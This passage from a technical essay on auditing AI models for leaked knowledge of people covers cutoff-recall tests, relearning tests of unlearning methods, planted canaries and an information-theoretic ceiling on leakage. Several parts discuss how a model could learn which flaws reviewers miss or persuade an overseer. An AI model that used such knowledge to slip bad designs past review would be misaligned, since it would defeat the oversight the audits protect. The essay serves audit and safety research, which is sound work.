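Mr. Chatterbox's limit is above 100%, so its clean result does not rule anything out. The TypewriterLM version with a known leak has a slightly better limit than the version without one, because it is better at recalling history. The 7% figure is uncertain because it rests on 21 correct answers about earlier events, and a different sample of events could easily have put it between 5% and 11%.

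The two rows for talkie show how much the result depends on the model's ability to answer questions. Both versions learned from the same historical corpus, but training talkie to answer questions raised its strict recall from 2.9% to 34.5%. An auditor should give a copy of the model this kind of training before testing it, and leave the original alone because the training adds new information. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, another modern model, to judge talkie's answers during this stage, and a smaller version of talkie began writing in numbered lists like those in web articles. The historical corpus contained no such articles, and the model picked up the habit from the judge's preferences. Shah and Garrabrant worried about the same route when they discussed human feedback.

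Even these limits are optimistic. An earlier event that is famous enough for a Wikipedia timeline may appear in hundreds of old books, while a leaked event may appear in only one, and models are worse at recalling facts that appear rarely in their training data. If talkie recalled such rarely mentioned events a tenth as often as ordinary ones, its limit would rise to 8.5%, and TypewriterLM's would rise from 7% to about 70%. For a fairer comparison, the auditor can search the corpus for earlier events that it mentions only once or twice, and divide by the model's recall of those instead.

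A smaller error in the other direction is that the corpus may not cover some of the earlier events, so dividing by recall makes the test look less sensitive than it is. Leaks also tend to come in groups, because one misdated series can describe dozens of later events. The questions therefore aren't independent, and 1,025 of them provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

### Shortcuts that mislead

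Asking a model what it was trained on may not produce a reliable answer, though it would be much easier than other tests. David Duvenaud, one of talkie's developers, wrote in a post quoted by Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* that, as far as the developers can tell, talkie can't work out its own cutoff date. A model may not even have a single cutoff date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly because different stages of training used data from different times. Similarly, a developer who cleans only the data for the first stage could end up with a model from which information about people is only partly removed.

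Judging a model by its style is also unreliable. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on about 2,000 passages from 1905 to 1914. They then used a classifier to estimate when the model's output was written, and compared the estimates with those for real passages from the period. The distance between the two distributions, where 0 means identical, was 0.002 for GPT-4o mini and 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. The classifier therefore failed to detect that GPT-4o mini had been trained on a century of later text, and placed its output slightly closer to the period than GPT-1914's.

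People did somewhat better when the test gave them something to compare. When Underwood and colleagues asked three experts whether single answers were plausible for 1914, the experts found the task hard and agreed only 79% of the time. The researchers then showed a new group four answers to the same question and asked which one came from a real book. This group chose the real one 56% of the time and the answer from a fine-tuned model 30% of the time. An auditor who asks people to look for signs of human modeling should probably give them a clean answer for comparison, rather than ask whether a single proof seems to anticipate its reader.

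### Questions for a model of mathematics

The historical tests are easier than the ones a technical corpus needs. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) used a language model to filter some of its training examples, keeping only "timeless" ones, and notes that most mathematics and coding problems pass. This filter makes sense for excluding recent events, but it wouldn't exclude mentions of people, because an exercise about Anna and Ben's apples is also timeless.

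A model trained on formal proofs may also be unable to read the questions. Unfamiliar wording lowers scores even for models trained on English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote 2,048 common-sense questions in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Examples in the prompt can teach a new format to some extent. Levine and colleagues showed their historical models several Python programs, and within 100 attempts the models solved a few new problems, but every correct program was a single line or a small change to an example. A proof model that had to learn English from its prompt would do so badly that its failure to show knowledge of people would be very weak evidence that its training data contained no human traces.

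It is better to question a model in its own notation. A physics model could be asked for numbers that depend on where people live, such as the strength of gravity. Suppose a developer used random values for gravity in every simulation. If the model still completes an equation for a falling body with 9.80665, the value probably leaked from a human source because, like the year of a historical event, it is nearly impossible to guess.

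For pure mathematics, an auditor could measure surprise at typical mistakes. Students often write $(a+b)^2=a^2+b^2$. The auditor would pair this with an equally false statement of the same length, such as $(a+b)^2=a^2+b^3$, and repeat this for thousands of mistakes. A model trained only on correct proofs has seen neither statement. If it finds the common mistakes less surprising, it may have learned something about how people go wrong, or it may only have seen $a^2+b^2$ in many true theorems. Kocur's method of subtracting a second model's gap would help here. Let $S$ be the average surprise on each kind of mistake. The quantity to measure is

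$$(S_{\text{random}}-S_{\text{human}})_{\text{audited}}-(S_{\text{random}}-S_{\text{human}})_{\text{reference}},$$

where the *reference model* is one whose exposure to the unwanted information is known. In this case, it would have the same design but would have trained only on theorems made by a program.

A third test would address Kumar and Garrabrant's concern more directly. The auditor gives the audited model and the reference model problems too hard for them and collects their wrong solutions. Reviewers then decide whether to accept each solution without knowing which model wrote it. If they accept more of the audited model's wrong solutions, and the errors are equally serious, something in that model is making errors harder to notice. This test estimates $P(L\mid\neg G)$, the chance that a bad design looks good, which determines how useful a review is. The estimate could still be high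 for an innocent reason, such as the audited model making subtler mistakes because it is better at mathematics.

The auditor also has to keep information about people out of the questions, because a model can use facts given in its prompt, as the filtered biology models did.

Most of these mathematical tests leave more room for luck than a question about a year. Suppose the auditor shows the model 1,000 pairs of true theorems, each with one theorem from a human library and one made by a program, and records which one the model rates as more probable. A model with no relevant knowledge would pick the human theorem about half the time. If the result is exactly 500, the 95% upper limit on the model's true rate is about 52.6%, which a model could reach if it had learned the answers to 5.2% of the pairs and guessed the rest. If the model instead got none of 1,000 unguessable questions right, the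 limit would be 0.3%. Matching that with pairs would take about 300,000 of them.

### A substitute for earlier events

Luo and colleagues could measure recall because TypewriterLM was allowed to learn history before 1914. A model meant to learn nothing about people has no permitted facts of that kind to test. Testing its recall of theorems is a poor substitute, because it may state theorems very well and still be unable to express what it has learned about their authors.

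A reference model trained on the uncleaned corpus can fill this gap. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines leakage similarly, by comparing a model with an otherwise identical one that never saw the later data. It also adjusts for how hard each question is, using evidence from outside the model, such as forecasts people made at the time. Levine and colleagues built this kind of comparison for talkie by training a "modern twin" with the same design on web text.

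However, a model trained on the whole uncleaned corpus has seen far more human traces than would survive a good filter, so its score would exaggerate the test's sensitivity to small leaks, just as recall of famous events does. The developer could also train reference models on mostly clean corpora that contain a known share of uncleaned documents. Suppose the fully uncleaned model answers 60% of the questions about people, and a model trained with 0.1% uncleaned documents answers 3%. If the audited model answers none of 1,000 questions, dividing the limit of 0.3% by the first score gives 0.5%, but dividing it by the second gives 10%, which is the relevant figure for a leak of 0.1% of documents.

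Questioning the model works best for separate facts, like the Earth's gravity or the year of an event. Luo and colleagues point out that their test could miss social values from after the cutoff, because finding them requires drawing out particular answers and judging them. Knowledge of what persuades a reviewer is more like a social value than a date, so questions about single facts could miss it too. Adding a small amount of uncleaned documents to the training data would show whether the auditor's questions can detect such knowledge, but only if the auditor has thought of questions whose answers it would change.

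## Testing by further training and by planting known facts

Two other tests don't depend on the model answering questions. In a *relearning test*, the auditor trains a copy of the model on the unwanted subject and measures how quickly it learns. In the other, the auditor adds randomly chosen facts to the data before training and then checks how many the finished model has learned.

### How fast a model relearns

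If the audited model learns a subject much faster than a similar model that was never trained on it, some of the knowledge was probably there already. Researchers have used this idea to test unlearning. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained "unlearned" models on unrelated data, and the models recovered almost all of the missing knowledge. The unrelated data couldn't have taught it, so the models must have kept it.

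The results of training on the unwanted subject itself are harder to interpret, because the model may be learning the facts for the first time. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) dealt with this by fine-tuning on some of the facts and testing on others that can't be guessed from them. Models treated with current unlearning methods recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

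An auditor could do the same with a physics model, for example by fine-tuning it on the Earth's gravity and the length of its day, then testing it on the frequency of mains electricity. This works less well for general knowledge of people, such as which mistakes reviewers overlook. Those mistakes resemble one another, so learning half of them would help the model with the rest. The auditor then has to compare learning speeds.

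Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep out biology, which made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens. Their method, SGTM (selective gradient masking), reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.

1. In each layer, the researchers set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. These are the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens and process it.
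2. When the model reads an article labeled as biology, training adjusts only the reserved parameters.
3. For 10% of the other articles, the researchers switch the reserved parameters off, so that the model learns to manage without them. The remaining articles train the whole network as usual.
4. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method is meant to cope with labeling mistakes. Training on a biology passage in an article labeled as history still tends to adjust the reserved parameters, because they already handle biology. The last step then deletes much of what the model learned from that passage.

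For the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. The weak filter in the table removes biology articles, and the strict filter also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a subject.

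| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model relearned biology seven times faster than the SGTM model, so RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge. The two filters differ by only 25 steps, although the weak one left in all the biology in medicine and chemistry articles. A relearning test can therefore easily detect knowledge that a developer has suppressed, but it may poorly detect traces that slipped past a filter.

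A model that is worse at everything might also relearn more slowly. The SGTM model had slightly worse general knowledge than the filtered models, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with copies of the filtered models saved earlier in training, when their general knowledge was about as good as the SGTM model's. The SGTM model still took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its error on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. An auditor should compare the whole learning curves, because the total number of steps doesn't show this early difference.

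Steps are also an awkward unit for reporting how much a model knows. In a separate experiment on simple stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the unwanted subject, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary reference models on the English stories plus a known number of Spanish tokens, $n$. This gave a curve $L(n)$ for the prediction error on Spanish. If the audited model's error is $L_a$, its equivalent exposure is the $n^*$ for which

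$$L(n^*)=L_a.$$

One SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, but it predicted Spanish only as well as a reference model trained on 965,000, or 0.7% as many. An auditor could similarly plot how fast reference models relearn after training on different amounts of ordinary text. A technical model might turn out to learn about people as fast as a reference model trained on 100,000 tokens of that text.

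### Why slow learning doesn't prove ignorance

*DETER* describes an experiment in which the developers removed the documents most related to medicine from a web corpus, up to 20% of its tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that adjusted the parameters to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on text from PubMed, a collection of biomedical literature, until it predicted new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. They used whichever learning rate reached that level fastest. At about 1 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens and the suppressed model needed 2.09 million, over 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, the suppressed model needed only 3 times as many.

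The suppressed model had been trained on medical documents that were missing from the filtered model's training data, yet it later learned medicine far more slowly. An auditor who took slow learning as a sign of ignorance would wrongly conclude that the suppressed model had been exposed to less medicine. *DETER* leaves open whether the slowness comes from missing knowledge or from how the model organizes what it has learned. Slow relearning is better evidence of ignorance if the developer has only trained the model in the ordinary way on cleaned data, because nothing in that training would push the model away from the subject. The auditor therefore needs a record of how the developer trained the model.

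The absolute numbers mean little without a reference model trained and tested the same way. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed more than 800 times as many tokens as the filtered model in *DETER*, though the two experiments used different subjects, corpora and model sizes. In *DETER*, the fine-tuning and test texts came from the same collection, so the models may have caught up partly by learning how PubMed papers are written.

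A model can also learn about people quickly even if its training data held no human traces. One trained on self-play games, for example, might do so because it has practice at anticipating opponents. A model trained on formal proofs would spend most of an English fine-tuning run learning to read. The auditor could instead fine-tune it to predict which of two flawed formal proofs a reviewer accepted, and compare it with a model trained only on proofs made by a program. In either case, the auditor should delete the fine-tuned copy afterwards.

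### The problem of having one humanity

The ideal comparison would be with models trained in worlds where people are different. A comment in the online discussion of Christiano's 2021 argument explained why. One way to keep a model from learning certain information is to train it against an adversary, a second model that tries to extract that information from the first model's internal states. Developers can tell whether the adversary extracted the information only if the adversary didn't already have it.

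This is easy to arrange if the forbidden information is a random number. It is much harder for "what humans are like", because mutual information requires a quantity that varies, and nobody can repeat the whole training process with humans who were different. If developers train the adversary on questions about people, it may learn the facts from those questions and succeed without extracting anything from the model. If they give it too little time or computing power to do so, it could easily miss facts that the model contains.

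The commenter was replying to someone who had linked to an essay, *policy restrictions and secret keeping ai*, which describes a hypothetical AI whose actions must carry no information about a chosen secret. The essay suggests human psychology as one possible secret, so that the AI couldn't brainwash anyone. But whether an action reveals the secret depends on which possible worlds the AI's designers consider.

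In one of the essay's examples, the secret is the three-digit code of a door lock, and in every possible world a burglar tries the codes from 0 to 500. The AI then can't acknowledge that a burglar is inside, because doing so would reveal that the code is no higher than 500. The problem disappears if the designers add worlds where the burglar starts at 999 and works down to 501. Nobody knows which alternative human psychologies to add in the same way. The essay's most workable case is a secret random number, because its possible values and their probabilities are known.

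### Planting a number

Planted facts bring this kind of randomness into the training data. Privacy researchers call them *canaries*, after the birds that warned miners of gas. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, used them to find out whether language models memorize private details such as credit card numbers. They added a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017" to the training data, with the digits drawn at random. After training the model, they ranked the planted number against all the other numbers that they could have drawn, from least to most surprising to the model. If $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of possibilities, then

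$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal R|-\log_2(\text{rank}).$$

With a billion possible numbers, the number ranked first has an exposure of about 30 bits. A number the model has never seen typically ranks near the middle, which gives about 1 bit.

In this example the planted number ranked first, even though it starts with 2 and the model's most likely next digit was 0. Someone who only let the model finish the sentence could have missed it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) also ranks planted codes by likelihood, because this can reveal that a model has slightly learned a code even when its generated answers show no sign of it.

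How strongly a model memorizes a planted text depends on the number of copies and the size of the corpus. Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, and trained it on a billion word sequences. The model showed no sign of memorizing the rarest phrases. A phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which puts it in the top thousandth of the alternatives. *Hubble* (2025) studies *dilution*, the weaker memorization of the same texts in a larger corpus, using models with 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

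An auditor should therefore plant facts at several frequencies in the full corpus and train exactly as the developer will train the final model. Carlini and colleagues found that two training methods could reach nearly the same accuracy but differ greatly in how much the model memorized.

### One hundred planted quirks

For human traces, the auditor can plant habits of style. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a suitable procedure, designed to check differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a single example can affect a model. Earlier audits trained a model hundreds of times, with and without one example. In this procedure, the auditor instead flips a separate coin for each of many examples to decide whether to include it, then trains the model once.

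Suppose an auditor invents 100 harmless quirks for a corpus of formal proofs. One quirk is to call the third variable `w` in proofs about divisibility, and another is to swap the two sides of the last equation in proofs about sums. The auditor flips a coin for each quirk. If it lands heads, a program rewrites 200 proofs to include the quirk, so about half the quirks go in. After training, the auditor scores each quirk by how much more probability the model assigns to it than to the usual form, and guesses that the 50 quirks with the highest scores were included.

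If the model took up nothing, its scores can't depend on the coins, and the number of correct guesses behaves like the number of heads in 100 flips. The auditor would get 59 or more right by luck only about 4% of the time. A score of 70 would happen by luck about once in 25,000 audits. If the model reveals the coin for a share $u$ of the quirks and the auditor guesses the rest, the expected accuracy is

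$$u+\frac{1-u}{2}=\frac{1+u}{2},$$

so 70 correct guesses suggest that $u$ is about 40%.

With a score of exactly 50, the model could still be revealing 17% of the coins, because the 95% upper limit on the accuracy is about 58.6%. Steinke and colleagues let the auditor skip unclear cases, which helps if the model picked up only a few quirks. If an auditor decided beforehand to guess only the ten highest and ten lowest scores and got 18 right, luck alone would produce a result at least that good about once in 5,000 audits.

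Choosing the planted values at random makes chance hits even rarer. The auditor could plant all 100 quirks, drawing each one's variable name at random from 1,000 possible names. If none of the planted names ranks first among its alternatives, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of quirks the model learned well enough to rank first is about 3%.

The coin flips also prevent systematic differences between the planted quirks and those left out. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) compares random planting to a randomized medical trial. In its example of a misleading audit, the included texts are books from before 2020 and the excluded ones are books from after 2023. Changes in vocabulary would let someone tell the two groups apart even if the model had memorized nothing. An auditor who planted the most natural-looking quirks and left out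 the odd ones would make the same mistake, because any model might assign higher probability to the natural ones, even without training on them.

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) show in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that the main obstacle to auditing with a single training run is interference between the effects of different planted items. Two quirks that both rename variables in the same proofs could make each other's effects harder to measure, so the auditor should spread them over unrelated proofs. According to *UniAud* (2025), one-run audits that use only a model's outputs can understate leakage compared with audits that also use its internals. A low score based on outputs is therefore a reason to look for the quirks with probes as well, which is easy because the auditor has a label for each one.

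Planted facts can test the cleaning too. If the auditor adds 1,000 invented surnames to the corpus before filtering and 10 survive, the filter misses about 1% of such names. This takes much less work than reading thousands of documents for traces the filter missed.

### Whether real traces are easier to learn

Planting a quirk tests how readily a model learns traces like that quirk. To apply the result to real human traces, the auditor has to argue that they are no easier to learn, but they may be easier for several reasons. Real traces may appear in millions of documents instead of 200. They can also reinforce one another, whereas the auditor chooses the planted quirks independently. Real traces may also help with the training task. For example, a laboratory's habits may help predict which molecules are active, while a random variable name helps only in the proofs that contain it.

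Carlini and colleagues advise choosing canaries to suit the test, with very unusual ones to approximate the worst case and ordinary-looking ones for a more typical case. However, they deliberately study information that is useless for the model's task, so a canary that is the worst case for rote memorization may still be harder to learn than a useful pattern spread thinly across the corpus.

The auditor can make the planted traces resemble an author's by linking two habits. If the coin lands heads, proofs that call a variable `w` also swap the sides of the last equation. If it lands tails, both habits appear just as often but independently. The auditor then checks whether seeing the first habit raises the probability the model gives to the second. If it does, the model has learned what one imaginary author does. This is closer to human modeling than memorizing a name, though it doesn't involve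 modeling anyone's beliefs or wants.

Varying the number of copies also helps show how often a habit must appear for the model to learn it. If the model takes up linked habits that appear in 1,000 proofs but not those in 100, it could probably also learn a real author's habits from 1,000 proofs. The test is less informative about traces that all human authors share. The model might ignore all 100 quirks and still learn how large a step a human reader can follow, because that trace is in every proof in the library and was never randomly left out.

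## Whether the remaining leakage can be bounded

Probes, questions and planted quirks can miss information about people that reached the model despite the developer's precautions. A mathematical limit on this *leakage* would hold whether or not an auditor thought of the right test. A developer might hope to prove that leakage is zero, that it stays below a known number of bits, or that the leaked bits are too few to help a capable system do harm. Almost no useful system can have zero leakage. There is a short proof of a limit in bits for data that a small program produces, but not for cleaned human text. Nobody has proved that such a limit would make a system safe.

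### A ceiling from the length of a program

Suppose a program $G$ produces the training data $D$ with the help of random numbers $R$. Let $A$ be the facts about people. (Earlier these facts were $H$, but here $H$ has its usual meaning in information theory, which is entropy.) The entropy $H(G)$ is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers it takes to identify the program the developers wrote. If the random numbers are independent of the people and the program taken together, then

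$$I(A;D)\le I(A;G,R)=I(A;G)\le H(G)\le \ell,$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\ell$ is the program's length in bits.

A computer generates the data $D$ from a program and random numbers, so by the data processing inequality, $D$ can't contain more information about people than those two contain together. The random numbers add nothing because they are independent of everything else. The program can't contain more information about people than its own length, $\ell$ bits. The inequality applies again when the developers train a model on $D$, so the model can't get more than $\ell$ bits about people from the data.

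If a board game's rules fit in a 2-kilobyte program, they can carry at most about 16,000 bits of information about people. That limit stays the same even if a model learns from a billion games of self-play, whereas every new page of human text can add more. Good language models can compress English to around one bit per letter, so 16,000 bits is enough for about 2,700 words, or five pages. The actual amount of information about people should be far lower, because most of the program describes how pieces move.

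The ceiling also avoids the problem of having only one humanity to study, because the limit $\ell$ holds whatever we assume about how people might have been different.

Applying it requires care about what counts as the program. Comments and variable names don't count because they don't affect the output, but library code that affects the output does, even if the program is a single line that calls a chess library. The programming language also matters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates a classic theorem that the length of the shortest program for a given output differs between any two general-purpose languages by at most a constant, but that constant could be larger than a 2-kilobyte program. A cautious developer would use a tiny language and add the length of its definition to the program's length.

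The random numbers can also invalidate the proof. A program seeded from the computer's clock reveals when somebody ran it, and a developer who tries several seeds and keeps a favorite has made a human choice.

The argument extends to real measurements if the reader already knows the physics. When a robot runs chemical reactions that a short program picks at random, the laws of physics determine the results, so the data contains no more information about people than the program does. Describing the peak at pH 8 in Jia and colleagues' random reactions would take only a few bits of the program. But a real laboratory also has impure reagents, badly calibrated instruments and less activity on weekends, which leave traces that come from neither the program nor the laws of physics.

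### Adding up the other choices

People also write the training program, choose its settings and decide which model to keep. Each choice can carry information into the finished model, so a bound on the leakage has to include the bits from these choices as well as those from the generator.

| Human choice | Most it can add |
|---|---|
| Keeping one of 1,000 training runs | 10 bits |
| Fifty settings, each with 32 possible values | 250 bits |
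| Choosing between two versions 10,000 times in a row | 10,000 bits |
| Writing a 20-kilobyte training program | 160,000 bits |
| Accepting or rejecting a million examples by hand | 1,000,000 bits |

The first row holds because identifying one of $N$ runs takes at most $\log_2 N$ bits. For a few rounds of testing, this supports Kumar and Garrabrant's expectation that outer-loop selection is weak, but the third row shows how the bits add up when a developer automates the selection. The last row shows how many bits individual judgments add. If the developer instead writes a one-line rule, such as a threshold on how well an example compresses, only the length of the rule counts, even if it sorts a trillion examples.

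The training program adds ten times as much to the ceiling as the game does. This may be less worrying than it sounds, since most of that code is arithmetic. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), an edited transcript of their debate, Garrabrant says he is not too worried about information that gets in when researchers take inspiration from how people make decisions. Shah replies that each extra bit of good decision-making a developer specifies should speed up learning, and that iterated amplification takes this to the extreme by drawing very many bits from people. A developer who wants a low ceiling therefore has to accept more of the evolution-like search that worried them both.

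*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) gives a tighter way to count design choices than file size, in order to estimate how far researchers have fitted their models to a test set they keep reusing. It defines a model's description length as the fewest bits that would let an expert referee reproduce the result, where the referee knows everything humanity knew when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. The description can be short because such a referee needs only instructions like "use the standard optimizer".

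For human traces, the referee would have to know mathematics and physics but nothing about people. The developer would have to spell out a standard optimizer to such a referee rather than just name it. A count made for human experts would be too low because it leaves out whatever habits the experts share.

### Why cleaned text has no such ceiling

The compressed size of a cleaned corpus is an upper limit on what it can leak about people. For 10 million documents of 2,000 letters each, at one bit per letter, that is 20 billion bits, over a million times the figure for the game. If a fixed program does the cleaning, the data processing inequality guarantees that the cleaned text reveals no more about people than the original text and the program together, but it doesn't determine how much less.

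Lowering the ceiling requires showing that most of the 20 billion bits come from the subject rather than the authors. In a chemistry textbook, the boiling point of ethanol comes from nature, but people choose whether to mention it, what example to put around it and how to order the chapters. Separating the two exactly would require knowing the probability of every textbook that other people might have written. Filters can be tested only against traces that people know how to label, and Horlboge and colleagues proved that no program can remove all traces of style from arbitrary code.

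The gap between a game and a library of textbooks leaves room for compromises. Suppose a program generates a million theorems and finds the proofs, and mathematicians pick the 100,000 theorems they consider worth keeping. The number of ways to make that choice is the binomial coefficient $\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000}$, so the choice can add at most

$$\log_2\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000}\approx 469{,}000\text{ bits}.$$

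This is far more than the game's 16,000 but about 40,000 times less than the ceiling for the cleaned documents. The mathematicians' judgment still shapes the corpus. The lower ceiling depends on a program writing the proofs in a fixed style. If the mathematicians write them, the ceiling has to include the compressed size of everything they wrote.

The argument does not help with text from a language model, because the model is part of the generator. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 112 billion bits long, and nearly all of them depend on human text.

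### What one innocent sentence can reveal

Zero leakage would require $I(A;D)=0$, which is Dalrymple's condition applied to every possible kind of builder. Pure noise meets it, but useful data almost never does, because somebody chose what to include.

Leakage is also hard to bound because data that reveals nothing by itself can reveal something when combined with other information. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should never let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet this standard.

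Their example is a database of the average heights of women of different nationalities, in a world where a person's exact height is a secret. Someone who hears that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little until they look up the average. Then they know her height, even if she isn't in the database.

The general proof builds such a remark for any secret, in four steps.

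1. Take the useful answers the database gives, which nobody could have guessed beforehand.
2. Distill them into a string of nearly random bits, $r$, as long as the secret $y$.
3. Reveal $y\oplus r$, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree.
4. Anyone with access to the database can work out $r$ and recover $y$. To anyone else, the revealed string looks random.

If the secret is 1011 and the database yields 0110, the revealed string is 1101. Comparing 1101 with 0110 bit by bit gives back 1011. Adding noise to the database doesn't prevent this, because an error-correcting code lets the attacker recover the same $r$ from answers that are only approximately right. The attack also takes little computation. Dwork and Naor stress that they have shown only that one arguably contrived attacker exists, and they don't conclude that people should stop trying to protect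 data.

A technical AI would get the outside knowledge from a prompt. A user might write, "Keep this shorter than most of the proofs you trained on, because the reviewers stop reading after that." The request contains no number, but a model that has learned the typical length of those proofs can be used to estimate how much its reviewers will read. A filter on the training data could have prevented this only by removing the lengths of the proofs.

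The theorem applies only if the answers were hard to guess. It therefore covers a human proof library, whose contents depend on its authors, but not a list of the first thousand primes, which is the same in every possible database.

It also leaves the ceiling in place, provided the developer keeps counting after training. If $\theta$ is the trained model and $Z$ is everything it later receives, then

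$$I(A;\theta,Z)\le I(A;\theta)+H(Z).$$

Someone with both the remark about Terry Gross and the database can learn her height, but they can't learn more bits than the two contain. Prompts can quickly exceed the ceiling. A hundred requests of 500 letters each contain about 50,000 bits, three times the ceiling for the game. If the developer resets the system after every request, the ceiling for each session is the training ceiling plus the bits in one request.

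### Why differential privacy protects the wrong thing

Dwork and Naor's way around their own result is to promise less. Since Terry Gross's height can leak whether or not she is in the database, they ask only that her record should make little difference. A randomized procedure $K$ is *$\varepsilon$-differentially private* if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ by at most one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

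$$P(K(D_1)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(K(D_2)\in S).$$

For a language model, $K$ is the training procedure, a record is a document and the output is the trained model. Developers usually meet the condition by limiting how much each document can change the parameters and then adding random noise. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, adding or removing one document changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11.

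The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. For $k$ records the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is 2.7 for ten documents and about 22,000 for a hundred. For a thousand documents it has 44 digits, which is effectively no protection. Dwork and Naor intend this, because statistical databases are meant to release facts about large groups. They write that privacy bounds should "disintegrate with increasing group size".

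A human trace that runs through the whole corpus is a fact about a large group. Differential privacy could stop a model from learning that one programmer likes short variable names, but it wouldn't stop the model from learning that programmers count in tens, or how large a step in a proof a human reader can follow. The developer could reduce $\varepsilon$ until $k\varepsilon$ is small even when $k$ is the number of documents in the corpus. But the trained model would then be almost the same whatever the documents contained, so it couldn't learn chemistry from them either.

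The same conflict arises with rarer traces. For the 2,000 documents that slipped past the filter in the earlier example, $\varepsilon=0.001$ would give a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. The same restriction would apply to any technical fact that appears in 2,000 or fewer documents, because the definition doesn't distinguish surnames from melting points.

Differential privacy is more useful when a trace belongs to a single source. A developer could treat all of one laboratory's molecules as a single record, which would limit how much the model learns about that laboratory's favorite targets. Papers shared between laboratories would complicate this grouping, as they do author-disjoint splits. The model could also still learn habits that most chemists share.

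### What a few thousand bits could do

A ceiling on the number of bits translates into a limit on guessing. Suppose a system with no data about people would guess some fact correctly with probability at most $p$. A program of $n$ bits can take at most $2^n$ forms, and the system can prepare one guess for each. Its chance of being right after training is therefore at most

$$2^n p.$$

This is a strong limit for knowledge that is both detailed and arbitrary, such as English vocabulary. Even if a system had a list of 10,000 words and a list of their 10,000 meanings, it would need about 118,000 bits to identify the right matching among the $10{,}000!$ possible ones. Word frequencies and related spellings would make real English somewhat easier, but most of the matching is a historical accident that no amount of intelligence could deduce. With 16,000 bits, a system could know about 1,200 of the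 words, and only if the game's rules held nothing but a dictionary. A system that had seen only the game would therefore know too little English to write a persuasive letter to its administrator.

Kumar and Garrabrant's audit could fail even if only four bits leaked. Suppose an error can go in any of 16 places in a design, and the reviewers always skip the same one. A system that guessed would find the unchecked place one time in 16, but a system with those four bits could find it every time. A ceiling of 16,000 bits can't rule this out, so the auditor would have to read the program and judge whether it could contain those four bits. That is at least possible with a 2-kilobyte file.

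The number of bits also matters less if a system can deduce the rest. A system that could simulate a million kinds of intelligent builder in detail would need only about 20 bits to pick out our kind, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million, and it could then study that simulation. Nobody knows whether such simulations are feasible, and they would presumably take an enormous amount of computation. But Chalmers had this kind of system in mind when he doubted that a sealed world could stay sealed.

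A milder version of the effect already exists. Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's game rules and training algorithm are short, yet training turns them into a large model that plays better than any person. By the usual measures of information, the model has learned almost nothing. They argue that those measures assume a reader with unlimited computing power. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules determine what happens on a grid of cells. A reader with unlimited computing power could run the rules, but one with less does better to learn about the moving shapes that emerge, which don't appear in the rules.

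Finzi and colleagues propose *epiplexity*, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. More exactly, it is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a computing budget. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. Simple repetition and random noise score low, while data with complex patterns scores high.

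Epiplexity counts structure of every kind, so it isn't a measure of human modeling. It does show that a generator's length is a poor guide to how much a model will learn. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) estimated epiplexity for problems that one language model set for another, and found that it varied with the type of problem and with both models. Stronger problem-setters generally produced more learnable information, but strengthening the problem-setter could reduce it if the two models did not improve together. These models had all learned from human text, so the experiment gives no evidence about how much a system could work out about people from a short program.

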